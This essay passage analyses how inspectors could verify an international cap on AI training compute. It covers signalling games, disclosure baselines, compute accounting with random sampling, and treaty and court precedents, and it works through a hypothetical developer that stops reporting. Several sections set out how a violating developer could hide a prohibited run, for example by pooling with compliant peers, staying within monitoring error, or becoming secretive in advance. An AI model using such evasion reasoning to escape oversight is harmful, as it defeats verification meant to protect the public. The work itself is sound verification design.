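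### Publishing as usual

States have hidden weapons programmes behind a normal record of cooperation. The Soviet Union filed its biological declarations, and Iraq let inspectors visit the nuclear sites it had declared. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) recounts that the inspection system largely missed Iraq's extensive secret programme, which used undeclared sites and foreign suppliers and came to light in 1991.

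In the earlier example of 2,000 invented developers, 60 violators and 57 compliant developers refused a cheap confidential check. If half of those 60 violators give a false answer instead, violators make up 34% of refusers, down from 51%. If all 100 violators copy compliant developers exactly, only three of them refuse, along with the same 57 compliant developers. Violators then make up 5% of refusers, the same as their share of all 2,000 developers, so the inspector learns nothing from a refusal about whether a developer is a violator.

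In what game theorists call a pooling equilibrium, violators and compliant developers behave alike, and neither group would gain by doing something else. In a separating equilibrium, they behave differently, and an observer can tell them apart with certainty. In mixed cases, they behave differently often enough for the observer to learn something.

*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) studies lies that sometimes leak evidence of the deception. In its computer security example, a defender may pass off a decoy as a real machine, and an attacker looks for signs that it is fake. Under pooling, honest and deceptive senders send the same message, so the receiver learns nothing from it and has to rely entirely on the leaked evidence. If that evidence is good enough, some pooling equilibria disappear, because a liar can no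 longer count on being believed.

They also found that a detector that catches most lies encourages more honesty than one that rarely raises false alarms. This is a problem for inspectors, because an alarm is weak evidence against a particular developer unless false alarms are rare. But their model is too pessimistic in assuming that every sender wants to mislead. A compliant developer wants inspectors to reach the right conclusion and will often help them do so.

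A violator's choice between refusing and lying depends on what each would cost. Suppose a refusal costs it R, in investigations and sanctions. A false answer costs F, for producing convincing records, plus a penalty P if inspectors catch the lie, which they do with probability q. The violator does better to lie if

F + qP < R.

Suppose the harm to a violator is 10 from refusing inspection (R), 1 from faking compliance (F), and a further 30 if it is caught lying (P). With these invented numbers, it will lie unless inspectors would catch at least 30% of lies. Punishing refusals more severely raises R, so if nothing else changes, more violators will lie instead of refusing. The developers that still refuse might then be mostly compliant ones whose lawyers object to inspection. For a refusal to be useful evidence of a violation, the agreement also has to make lying worse for violators than refusing.

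### When appearances are expensive

Publishing a long system card takes a lot of resources, but it takes about as many for a violator as for a compliant developer, so it doesn't help tell them apart. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses a similar problem between states, which is how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive government could feign restraint until it had the advantage and then break its word, so a promise is credible only if the government would lose more by breaking it than it could gain.

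A useful demand is therefore one that a compliant developer can meet with its existing records but a violator can meet only by making something up. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes sensors that would measure a data centre's power use, so that inspectors could check whether the declared work adds up to the expected total. A developer that had diverted chips to a prohibited run would have to explain the shortfall.

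A large developer could hide a forbidden training run more easily than a small one. At 40% of their peak speed, H100 chips would need about 700,000 chip-hours to perform 10^24 operations, the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. A company with 1,000 H100s would have to explain what all of them were doing for 29 days. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, so the same run would take about 0.005% of its computing for a year. Baker and colleagues warn that a small fraction of a developer's total computing could fall within a monitoring system's margin of error.

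Spending is no better a clue at that scale. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $1.4 million, too little to stand out in OpenAI's annual bill. Missing compute and unexplained spending are good evidence against a small company, or against a large one that goes far beyond the limit. A frontier developer that went slightly over the limit could easily keep its accounts looking normal.

Staff may be harder to conceal because any of them could talk. Baker and colleagues list who would know about different violations. If a developer misreported a run on chips that inspectors knew about, the researchers involved, the officials who ordered it and anyone who had defeated the monitoring would know. If it used a secret data centre, it would need more accomplices, because builders, maintenance workers, suppliers, and finance and legal staff would also know.

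That advantage may not last. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) points out that most AI research now needs both human experts and compute, but once AI systems can do the research themselves, it will need only compute. Observers could then no longer expect to detect a secret project by noticing that well-known researchers had left their jobs or stopped publishing.

A developer can also postpone all these difficulties by staying within the rules for now. Some states have done this with nuclear technology, building up their abilities under the legal cover of a civilian programme and leaving the decision about a weapon until later. An AI developer could similarly buy chips and hire staff for years without breaking a training cap, and its clean record would be genuine. Patell and Guest add that intentions change, because new people take charge or the existing leaders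 want more once they could get it. Several years of honest reports justify some trust, but they can't show what the developer will decide next year.

### Becoming secretive in advance

A developer that expects inspectors to compare its behavior with its past behavior can become more secretive in advance. It might stop publishing something a year before an agreement takes effect. Observers would notice, but no rule would yet apply, and by the time one did, withholding that information would be the developer's normal practice. Companies have already rewritten their safety commitments openly and legally, and disclosure habits are even easier to change.

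Developers can also lower the baseline together without conspiring. The Transparency Index scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, and all five ranked in the exact middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an especially low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, each could safely publish a little less whenever the others did, and the group could become much more secretive without any member standing out.

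Frontier developers could hardly disclose less about total training compute, since none in the 2025 index disclosed it. But OpenAI and Anthropic could stop publishing the loss curves they began releasing in late 2026. If both did so before an agreement began, a comparison that started on the agreement's first day would not show that they had ever published the curves.

One remedy is to compare developers' secrecy with what was normal in a fixed period that ended before negotiations started. Climate diplomats did something similar in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which measured most countries' emissions against 1990 levels, so no country could get a looser target by polluting more during the talks. If negotiators instead announced in 2027 that 2028 would be the reference year, every developer would have a reason to say as little as possible in 2028.

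Kyoto also shows the drawback, because Russia's economy collapsed after 1990 and it could meet its target without doing anything. Disclosure by AI developers has changed just as much in less time. Among the six companies in all three editions of the Transparency Index, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, but Wan and colleagues ranked them last and second to last in 2025. AI21 Labs improved greatly. All six faced the same questions within each edition, so these rankings are more reliable than the changes in their scores.

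If 2023 were the reference year, Meta and OpenAI would always be under suspicion, while AI21 Labs could publish much less than it does now without falling below its 2023 level. With any fixed reference period, developers that became more secretive for innocent reasons, such as a lawsuit, would also look suspicious.

Developers with honest reasons could register each change with the verification body when they made it. A developer planning a violation could register an innocent reason too, but later events might contradict it. If it blamed a copyright suit, for example, inspectors could ask why it stayed silent after the suit ended. Even with a register, a fixed period seems better for measuring how far the whole industry has drifted than for accusing one company.

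### Safe Superintelligence and other companies with no record

A new company has no past to compare it with. Some well-funded ones also have no product, so they never reach the launch that normally prompts a system card. The clearest example is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, founded with two colleagues in June 2024. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* reports that SSI has raised about $8 billion and employs roughly 50 people, but has released no model, product or paper.

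SSI explained its silence at the start, when its founders promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" (Fortune, 2024). Judged by its own declarations, the company has behaved normally, and a sudden launch would be the departure. It looks extremely secretive compared with OpenAI or Anthropic, but most of what those companies publish describes models that customers can use. Legal duties also provide little basis for judging SSI's silence, since the heaviest ones in California's SB 53 apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and SSI has no revenue.

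An observer therefore can't learn anything from SSI's silence, even though the company is about to become much more relevant to a compute cap. Nvidia invested in SSI in July 2026. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expects to have ten times as much compute within a year. Neither company disclosed the size of the investment, which FutureSearch estimates at $5 billion.

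NVIDIA (2026) states that it joined this partnership after "rare access into the company's closely guarded research". SSI can evidently show its work to an outsider in confidence when it has a strong enough reason. This doesn't prove that SSI would give a verification body access, because Nvidia is an investor and a supplier, not an inspector, and SSI could choose what to show it. Nvidia also knows what hardware it has sold, so an inspector could learn something about SSI's compute from Nvidia without asking SSI.

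SSI could take years to develop a public record. FutureSearch gives it an 8% chance of releasing or announcing anything in 2026, down from 38% in August, when a rumoured launch did not happen. FutureSearch also gives a 42% chance that SSI will still have shown nothing by the end of 2028.

Nobody has produced evidence that SSI's real reasons differ from those it gave. A verification body that treated every such company as a suspect would be punishing them for being new or for not selling anything. But if new companies were exempt, a violator could move a prohibited project into one. The sensible compromise is to ask new and silent companies the same confidential questions as everyone else and to disregard how little they publish.

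### Work for governments

An established developer can also lose its baseline by taking on classified work. The US Defense Department has made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million, and Patell and Guest think the government and AI companies may become more closely intertwined. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider a scenario in which the US government runs a national project to build advanced AI and absorbs other developers' projects.

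A company absorbed in this way would behave very differently than it had before, and it would have a lawful reason that it might not be allowed to disclose. That reason would be the same whether the government wanted better translation software or a model far above the cap. The government could also tell the company to keep publishing its usual system cards, and outsiders would then see no change.

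A state project that was never public is even harder to detect, because it has no public disclosures that could stop. Scher examined how governments could verify limits on AI research and concluded in June 2026 that the hardest challenge is the risk of data centres that the verification authorities don't know about. He worries about three kinds of violator: covert state projects, established companies, and rogue academics or small groups. Judging developers by their public disclosures could help only with established companies, and perhaps with an academic who used to publish.

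Research can require very little hardware. About half of the algorithmic advances used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. Scher calls clusters of that size effectively undetectable, though he adds that developers often need much larger experiments to find out whether an idea works at scale.

A large training run leaves more traces, but not necessarily enough to be detected. Figures from Scher and Thiergart imply that a data centre drawing 10 megawatts could run about 7,700 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, those chips would reach the draft agreement's limit in under four days. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of roughly 500 data centres above that size worldwide, and the work chips can do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. To detect such projects, they look to spies, whistleblowers, accidental leaks and interviews, none of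 which depend on what a developer normally publishes.

### What is normal among a dozen companies?

Even among well-known developers, there may be only a dozen comparable ones, which is too few to establish what compliant developers normally do. Suppose 12 compliant developers all agree to a confidential check. This wouldn't show that compliant developers never refuse one, because even if 22% of such developers would refuse, there would still be a 5% chance of 12 agreements in a row.

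In the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, a refusal could make a violation more likely than not only if compliant developers refused less than about 5.3% of the time. To be 95% confident that their refusal rate is that low, the observer would need to ask about 55 compliant developers and have none refuse. There aren't that many developers at the frontier. Asking the same 12 five times wouldn't help, because a company that agreed once will probably agree again for the same reasons. The observer would also have to know that all 12 were compliant, which is what the observer is trying to find out.

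With so few companies, a comparison between countries can depend on one or two of them. In the 2025 Transparency Index, the nine American companies scored about 43 on average and the four others about 35. Wan and colleagues attribute most of the American lead to fuller information about how people may use the models, which is unrelated to training. If Israel's AI21 Labs is excluded, the non-American average drops to about 25, and the American companies look far more open. If IBM and Writer are excluded instead, the American average drops to about 31, close to the average of 29 for China's Alibaba and DeepSeek.

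An American inspector who had learned what was normal from American companies could easily mistake a Chinese company's ordinary habits for signs of guilt. A Chinese developer might publish less in English, report to a different regulator, or never have made the promises that American companies made to the White House. A Chinese inspector could make the same mistake about an American company that followed its lawyers' advice.

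Comparing each company only with others from its own country would remove this bias, but a group of four or five companies is an even weaker guide to what is normal. Also, if their government had ordered all of them to take part in a prohibited project and say nothing, none would stand out from the others.

Rival governments may be inclined to assume the worst. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system. These researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. An official who thinks this way could read one company's refusal as its government's decision to cheat. That mistake could lead to what most concerns Patell and Guest, which is a state attacking to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage in AI.

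### Is a weak test still worth having?

A test that can't prove cheating may still help inspectors decide where to look. Scher makes this argument about lie detectors, which are unreliable but could prompt further investigation. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings with focused investigations, which would cost too much to use on everyone. The expense and disruption of these investigations would also give compliant developers a reason to be careful, which should reduce false alarms.

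Suppose one of 12 known developers is a violator and inspectors can thoroughly investigate three a year. They could choose the three at random, or start with developers that missed their own disclosure schedules and fill any remaining places at random. As in the earlier example, each compliant developer has a 20% chance of missing its schedule.

| How often the violator misses its schedule | Chance of being investigated, random choice | Chance of being investigated, late developers first |
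|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 25% | 41% |
| 20%, like everyone else | 25% | 25% |
| Never | 25% | 9% |

A careless violator is much more likely to be investigated if inspectors start with late developers. A violator that imitates its peers perfectly is no worse off than if inspectors chose at random, and one that takes special care to be punctual is much safer, because inspectors will go to other companies first. Inspectors should therefore choose some developers at random. If they chose two of the three that way, every developer would face at least a 17% chance of investigation, however punctual it was.

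The test can also deter some violations by making them less rewarding. If nobody reacts to refusals, a violator loses nothing by refusing. Once a refusal leads to a loss of 10, as in the earlier example, the violator has to accept either that loss or the loss from lying, whichever is smaller. If inspectors catch 20% of lies, the loss from lying is 7. A developer that expected to gain 5 from a prohibited run would then give it up, while one that expected to gain 20 would go ahead. The gains from powerful AI may look enormous to the developers closest to building it, so the test will probably deter small violations better than large ones.

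All of these benefits cover only the 12 developers on the list. A thirteenth project in a secret data centre would not be on the schedule or in the draw, and investigators sent to a company with late paperwork cannot look for it at the same time.

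## How could an agreement make a refusal informative?

Under any agreement, inspectors can learn little from the silence of a project that nobody knows about. An agreement can make refusals more informative when inspectors already know the developer, because negotiators can decide in advance what each developer must disclose and how hard that will be. Most disclosure today is customary, so a developer that stops disclosing has usually broken no rule. An agreement could instead require developers to give a named item to a named recipient by a fixed date, and make this so easy and safe that compliant developers hardly ever refuse.

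Making the duty easy to meet matters as much as imposing it. A refusal is strong evidence of a violation only when very few compliant developers refuse. If the duty were burdensome, many compliant developers would refuse too, and inspectors would again have to guess which developers were violating the agreement.

### A short, fixed list

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues already contains part of such a list. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each member state would give the technical body a register of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and update it at least every 90 days. The register would include the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips, and how they connect to one another. States would also have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, even within the same country.

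But the list is open-ended, because the technical body may ask for any further documentation about a training run in the monitored band. Investigators would like that power, but it would make refusals weaker evidence, because even compliant developers will refuse some unexpected requests. The standard nuclear safeguards agreement limits the IAEA to the minimum information it needs to do its job. An AI agreement could similarly treat a refusal as a breach only if the requested item is on a closed list. Inspectors could still ask for other things, but a developer could refuse without breaching the agreement.

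The draft requires member states, not companies, to report, so if a report were missing, the technical body couldn't tell whether the state or the company had withheld it. Each state could solve this by requiring developers by law to file by one date and promising to forward the filings by a later one, with a dated receipt at each stage.

### Registration, records and signatures

Scher lists ways to verify compliance with limits on AI research, and three of his proposals for declared organisations would also work for a compute cap. One is pre-registration, in which a developer submits its research plans before starting work and the verification body screens them, perhaps automatically. The United States already requires advance review of drug trials and experiments on people, though that review is much slower than automated screening would be.

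Registration would mainly prevent accidents, since a developer would learn that a plan was forbidden before carrying it out. Scher adds that it may reduce plausible deniability, because a developer could no longer say it hadn't realised the work was forbidden. If inspectors later find prohibited work, either the developer registered it and the verification body wrongly allowed it, or the developer bypassed registration, which is itself a flagrant violation.

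This argument leaves out honest mistakes about whether a plan needs registering. The developer that counted two 8-bit operations as one, and so calculated that its run fell just below the reporting line, wasn't trying to evade anything. A wide gap between the registration line and the ban deals with most such mistakes. In the draft the gap is a factor of 100, and miscounting 8-bit operations accounts for a factor of only two, so it couldn't explain why a developer failed to register a run above the ban. Research plans are harder to handle because, as Scher concedes, it is difficult to predict what a line of research will lead to. Estimating the computation for a training run is far easier.

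Scher also proposes that developers keep records for inspectors to audit, such as meeting notes, code changes and logs of what the chips were doing, and hand over selected ones on request. Developers would probably accept this more readily than full-time auditors in their offices, but the records would be weaker evidence. Inspectors could compare them with things harder to fake, such as the products a developer has released. A developer could also keep a cryptographically signed ledger of its code, so that nobody could later rewrite an entry without being noticed. A developer with a duty to keep such records can't use a missing figure as an excuse, because failing to keep the figure is itself a breach.

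His third proposal is for several employees from different divisions, perhaps five or more, to sign periodic statements that no prohibited research is under way or planned. American law already requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for false statements. Signed statements cost very little, but Scher thinks they would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary, which could presumably choose five people who knew nothing. They would be more useful if the verification body picked the signatories at random from the teams that run the chips. If an engineer then declined to sign, inspectors would have a good reason to ask for an interview.

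The combined list might look like this. The register, the estimate before a run and the notice of chip transfers come from the draft.

| Item owed | When | Why it is cheap for a compliant developer |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | Every 90 days | It needs an inventory anyway |
| Computation used in each run above 10^22 operations | Estimate before the run, total afterwards | It has to plan the run and pay for it |
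| Account of all chip-hours | Every 90 days | Its scheduling software can log them |
| Notice of chip transfers | 14 days before | It plans most moves well ahead |
| Notice of any change in what it reports | 30 days before | It fills in a short form |
| Signed staff statements | Every 90 days | It loses a few hours of staff time |

Notice of changes is useful because it shows when the developer gave its explanation. Suppose a developer plans to switch to new chips in June and will need a different way of counting operations. If it tells the verification body in May, inspectors can test its explanation for the resulting gap in its figures against what happens next. An explanation first given after inspectors have noticed the gap is less useful.

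### Claiming confidentiality

The Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors visit commercial chemical plants, has detailed rules for protecting secrets. A member state can mark the information it supplies as confidential, and the inspecting organisation must then restrict it to staff who need it. During an inspection, a state may protect sensitive information as long as it still meets its obligation to demonstrate compliance. It may cover equipment or log off computers during a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit requested by another member. But if it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern some other way.

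An AI agreement could turn this principle into a standard form. A developer would name the item it wanted to protect, describe the harm disclosure would cause, say when the claim would expire, and offer another way to answer the inspectors' question. California's SB 53 already requires part of this when a developer redacts a published report. A completed form would not count as a refusal, but one that offered no alternative would.

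The draft by Scher and colleagues has a serious weakness, because its technical body would pass everything it learns to the United States and China. The nuclear model forbids the IAEA from giving what it learns to any state, with narrow exceptions. Under the draft's rule, even a compliant Chinese developer might well refuse to show its training code. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors let only part of a team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. That protects a company from careless auditors, but the draft's rule would still send the material to a rival government.

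A compromise would be to give the US and Chinese governments the answer to each question while the underlying files stayed in the developer's building. Scher and colleagues expect each government to insist on its own analysis, so both might reject this. They would be more likely to accept it if both could trust the method that produced the answer.

### Checks that answer yes or no

Inspectors enforcing a compute cap need to know whether any training run exceeded it, not how the developer trained its models, and researchers have proposed ways to find out without exposing the code or data. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. The developer keeps a registry of everything its chips do, and inspectors confirm that the entries are true, partly by re-running some of the work on other computers. They then check whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a prohibited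 run.

No developer would want its code running on a foreign government's machines, so the re-runs have to happen somewhere both sides trust. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre, verified by both sides, that could run computations without revealing their contents. It would take in the developer's files and release only a verdict. According to Baker and colleagues, small clusters that both sides can physically secure still have to be built.

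Random sampling would keep the work manageable for a small developer. A company with 4,000 H100s has 8.64 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. At 40% of their peak speed, the chips would need about 700,000 of those hours, or 8%, to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations. To hide such a run, the company would have to put false descriptions on 8% of its chip-hours. If inspectors chose n chip-hours at random and could always recognise a false entry by re-running the work, their chance of missing every false one would be

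0.92^n

which falls below 5% once n reaches 36. The company would have to submit its registry before learning which entries inspectors had chosen. A run in the faster 8-bit format would use fewer hours, so inspectors would need about twice as many samples to catch it.

The same method works badly for a very large developer. One with 1.7 million H100-equivalents could fit the prohibited run into about 0.02% of a quarter's computing, so inspectors would need roughly 16,000 samples for the same confidence. Re-running the same job can also give slightly different results each time, so a false entry might pass as ordinary variation and an honest one might fail.

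Yes-or-no answers can also reveal more than they seem to. If inspectors may ask whether a run was below any figure they choose, they can keep halving the range until they have the number. Starting from a range of 10^22 to 10^24 operations, they could locate the total to within about 4% with seven questions. The agreement should therefore fix the thresholds in advance, so that the answers reveal only whether a run was above or below each one.

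Most of this technology isn't ready. The assessments below come from Baker and colleagues, except the last, which comes from Scher and Thiergart.

| Check | What inspectors could learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Whether the chips did what the developer declared | Not ready, with severe security problems to solve |
| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Not ready, since both the hardware and the analysis need development |
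| Power sensors combined with re-runs | Whether the declared work is real and adds up to the expected total | Not ready, since it needs sensors and trusted clusters |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Whether staff know of undeclared work | Mostly ready, but nobody knows how well they would work |
| Physical inspection of data centres | Whether the declared chips are still there | Ready, if states allow access |

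Baker and colleagues also designed these checks for workloads that use thousands of chips over several months. A much smaller or shorter run could break the draft's low cap, so even a mature version of the checks might not suit it.

Scher and Thiergart are fairly hopeful about verification because more physical access can often make up for missing technology. But that makes the checks available now more intrusive than the ones researchers hope to build. A larger number of compliant developers would have good reasons to refuse them, so a refusal in the agreement's first few years would be weaker evidence of a violation than the same refusal later.

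### What existing law does with a refusal

In many countries, a court can punish a driver for refusing a breath test without deciding whether the driver had been drinking. International law similarly separates the finding that a state wrongly refused to cooperate from the finding that it did what it was suspected of, though there is some disagreement about how far the first finding can support the second.

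Nuclear safeguards offer the closest model. INFCIRC/153 is the basis for the IAEA's agreements with states that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Under its paragraph 19, the agency's board may report a state to the UN Security Council if the agency is "not able to verify" that the state has not diverted nuclear material to weapons. Carlson explains in *IAEA safeguards* (2022) that the negotiators chose this wording because they doubted that inspectors would ever find conclusive proof of diversion. They also wanted to protect states from trivial complaints, so the board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. If the state ignores that opportunity, the board has another reason to act.

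Carlson argues that a state that refuses to cooperate commits a serious breach, even if the board never decides whether the state diverted material. He wouldn't count it as a refusal if a state with a major safety problem at a site kept inspectors out for a while, as long as the state made an honest effort to satisfy them some other way. To conclude that a state diverted material, the board would need evidence that made diversion more likely than not, and it would have to investigate any reasonable explanation the state offered.

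South Korea and Egypt both benefited from this caution. Each had failed to declare nuclear material or activities. The board considered the failures very serious in both cases but didn't find either country in non-compliance. Carlson attributes such failures to causes like poor training, miscommunication and weak regulators, and he sees all three in these cases. It would have been much harder to explain a hidden enrichment plant that way.

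Iran's case shows how a board can word its conclusions when it lacks answers. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran's failures to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material amounted to non-compliance. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month, and for a year afterwards inspectors could not verify Iran's declared stock of enriched uranium. The board repeated its finding in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a resolution passed by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions. In a separate paragraph, the resolution stated that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons, but it did not accuse Iran of diverting any.

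Trade law provides more detail on what a tribunal may infer from a refusal. In *Canada – Aircraft*, a dispute from the late 1990s, Brazil accused Canada of illegally subsidising exports of regional jets. The WTO panel asked Canada for the terms of one financing deal. Canada refused, arguing that Brazil hadn't yet made a basic case and that the panel's rules for protecting business secrets were inadequate. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected both arguments. A government that could decide for itself when to answer would control the fact-finding, and Canada itself had proposed the confidentiality rules, to which the panel had made only one change.

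Canada had therefore failed to meet an obligation, but Brazil still didn't get the inference it wanted. The Appellate Body explained that an adverse inference has to follow reasonably from the facts and is not a punishment for withholding information. The panel had found too little to support one, partly because Brazil hadn't tried to show that the deal was on better terms than the market offered. The Appellate Body ruled that the panel had made no legal error, according to *Dispute Settlement*, a Canadian government summary.

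The International Court of Justice faced a similar problem in *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. Because Albania controlled its own territory, Britain couldn't gather evidence there, and the court accepted that a victim in this position may rely more freely on inference. It did not shift the burden of proof to Albania, and it required much greater certainty for the gravest charge, that another state had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. But it found that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge, since Albania had been watching the channel closely. Britain also refused to produce certain orders, citing naval secrecy, and the court drew no conclusion from that refusal beyond what the events showed.

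A developer controls its data centre much as Albania controlled its coast, so inspectors could reasonably draw inferences from power records or staff interviews when the developer withholds its logs, but they would still need some evidence of this kind. Baker and colleagues mention that an AI agreement could either presume that an uncooperative party has committed a substantive violation or define non-cooperation as a procedural violation. They cite nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent for the presumption. Carlson's account supports a weaker version, in which the state has to explain itself but the board still has to weigh the explanation. The procedural option seems better for AI developers because it doesn't require anyone to guess what a refusal conceals.

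### A developer stops reporting

Suppose a developer called Larch has 4,000 H100s in a declared data centre. An agreement forbids training runs above 10^24 operations, and for two years Larch has reported the computation used in each of its runs. In April, its quarterly report omits these figures.

| Step | What would help to clear Larch | What would raise concern |
|---|---|---|
| Query | It left the figures out by mistake and supplies them within days | It doesn't reply, or it replies that it has decided not to report |
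| Explanation | Its reason fits the missing figures, and it offers another way to supply them | Its reason fits some other information, or keeps changing |
| Comparison with peers | Similar developers stopped reporting after the same event | Larch alone stopped |
| Confidential check | It has too few unexplained chip-hours for a prohibited run | It has enough for one, or it refuses the check |
| Finding | Inspectors can verify that it respected the cap | They can't verify this, or they find evidence of a prohibited run |

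The technical body sends a query to Larch's government, which has five days to clarify under the draft's timetable. Most cases should end at this stage, with an apology and a corrected form. Here, the government replies on the fourth day that Larch filed on time but has declined to give the figures.

Larch explains that a group of authors sued it in February, and that its lawyers have told it to disclose nothing about training. The lawsuit is real, but it would be a reason to hide the sources of Larch's data, not its compute total. Cautious lawyers often give blanket advice, so inspectors should ask whether Larch's lawyers would accept a confidential filing before suspecting bad faith. If a court had forbidden Larch to release the records, that would explain the refusal, and the technical body could ask the court for an exception.

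Inspectors then look at three other developers that authors have sued. All three still report their compute, so the lawsuits don't explain Larch's silence very well. But Larch's lawyers may be more cautious than the others', so inspectors can use this comparison only to decide whether to take the next step.

The technical body offers to check Larch's chip-hours on site and to report only whether they leave room for a prohibited run. Larch agrees. Inspectors account for 8.58 million of its 8.64 million chip-hours, including time when the chips stood idle, which leaves 60,000 unexplained. Even at the chips' top speed in the 8-bit format, 60,000 chip-hours would be enough for only about 4 × 10^23 operations, less than half the limit. Inspectors can therefore rule out a prohibited run on those chips that quarter. But they should carry the 60,000 hours forward, because the same gap in three quarters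 would add up to enough for a prohibited run.

The finding would then be that Larch broke its duty to report on time, for which it might pay a fine, and that inspectors verified its declared chips stayed within the cap.

The check might instead have left 1.2 million chip-hours unexplained, enough for 1.7 × 10^24 operations at 40% of peak speed. Larch might say that its logging software had failed, or that a large part of the cluster had been switched off. Power records could distinguish between these explanations, because idle chips draw much less electricity than busy ones. If the chips had been busy all quarter and Larch couldn't say what they were doing, inspectors would have evidence that they could never get from a refusal alone. They would have good reason to interview staff and ask for copies of the models Larch had trained.

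Or Larch might refuse the check altogether. The technical body could then find that Larch had broken its duty to cooperate and that nobody could verify its compliance with the cap. It should not announce that Larch had trained a forbidden model unless it had positive evidence, such as the model itself, training logs or employee testimony. The refusal could add weight to that evidence, especially if Larch had rejected every safeguard it was offered.

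The draft already provides a sensible response to a refusal. If the technical body can't get enough assurance about how AI hardware is being used, the hardware must be switched off and stay off under verification. This doesn't require a finding of guilt, and Larch could end the shutdown by accepting the check. Judges in some countries use the same approach when they jail a witness until the witness agrees to testify. A shutdown would hurt an otherwise compliant developer only while it refused the check. But a shutdown would come too late to stop a violator that had already finished training, so inspectors would also need access to the building.

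The draft agreement provides for challenge inspections, with access within 24 hours, but the executive council must approve them by consensus. Either of its first two members, the United States and China, could therefore block an inspection of its own developers. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a much larger council vote to stop it. A council of two could similarly let an inspection proceed unless both members objected. However, Scher notes that no state has ever used its right to demand a challenge inspection under the Convention, so there is no record of how well its rule works in practice.

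### Lawful secrecy, trade secrets and politics

Some developers will object that a duty to answer penalises lawful secrecy. The closed list and the confidentiality form mostly answer this objection, because a developer can keep everything else to itself and can offer another way to establish each answer. They don't help a developer that rejects the duty on principle. xAI might do so, since it has claimed a constitutional right not to tell the government how it trains models. If a court upheld such a claim, the member state would still have to provide the assurance, and inspectors would have to get it from chip suppliers or power records. They should record the refusal as a legal dispute and infer nothing from it about the size of Larch's or anyone else's training runs.

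Developers will also worry that inspectors will look for trade secrets. Fixed questions limit what inspectors can ask, and the draft bans them from removing data. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors in an audit without letting them influence its conclusions. Developers could use the same stage to point out anything in a finding that would help a rival. They should also be able to claim compensation for a leak. Compensation wouldn't restore the secret, but the prospect of paying it would give the verification body a reason to collect as little information as possible.

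Political misuse is harder to prevent. A government could overwhelm a rival's leading company with queries, or treat a late form as proof that the rival's government is hiding violations. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country and requires both the inspected party and the party that requested the inspection to approve the inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that abuses its right to demand an inspection may have to pay part of the cost, which is a further deterrent. An AI agreement could also require the technical body to publish how many queries each government had raised and how many had led to anything.

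None of these limits would stop a government from misusing the system against its own people. Scher warns that governments could use some of his mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A ministry with the power to interview researchers and read their notes could easily use it for purposes unrelated to a compute cap. Negotiators could restrict those powers to declared developers and let international staff attend the interviews, but a government determined to intimidate its researchers could still do so after the staff left.
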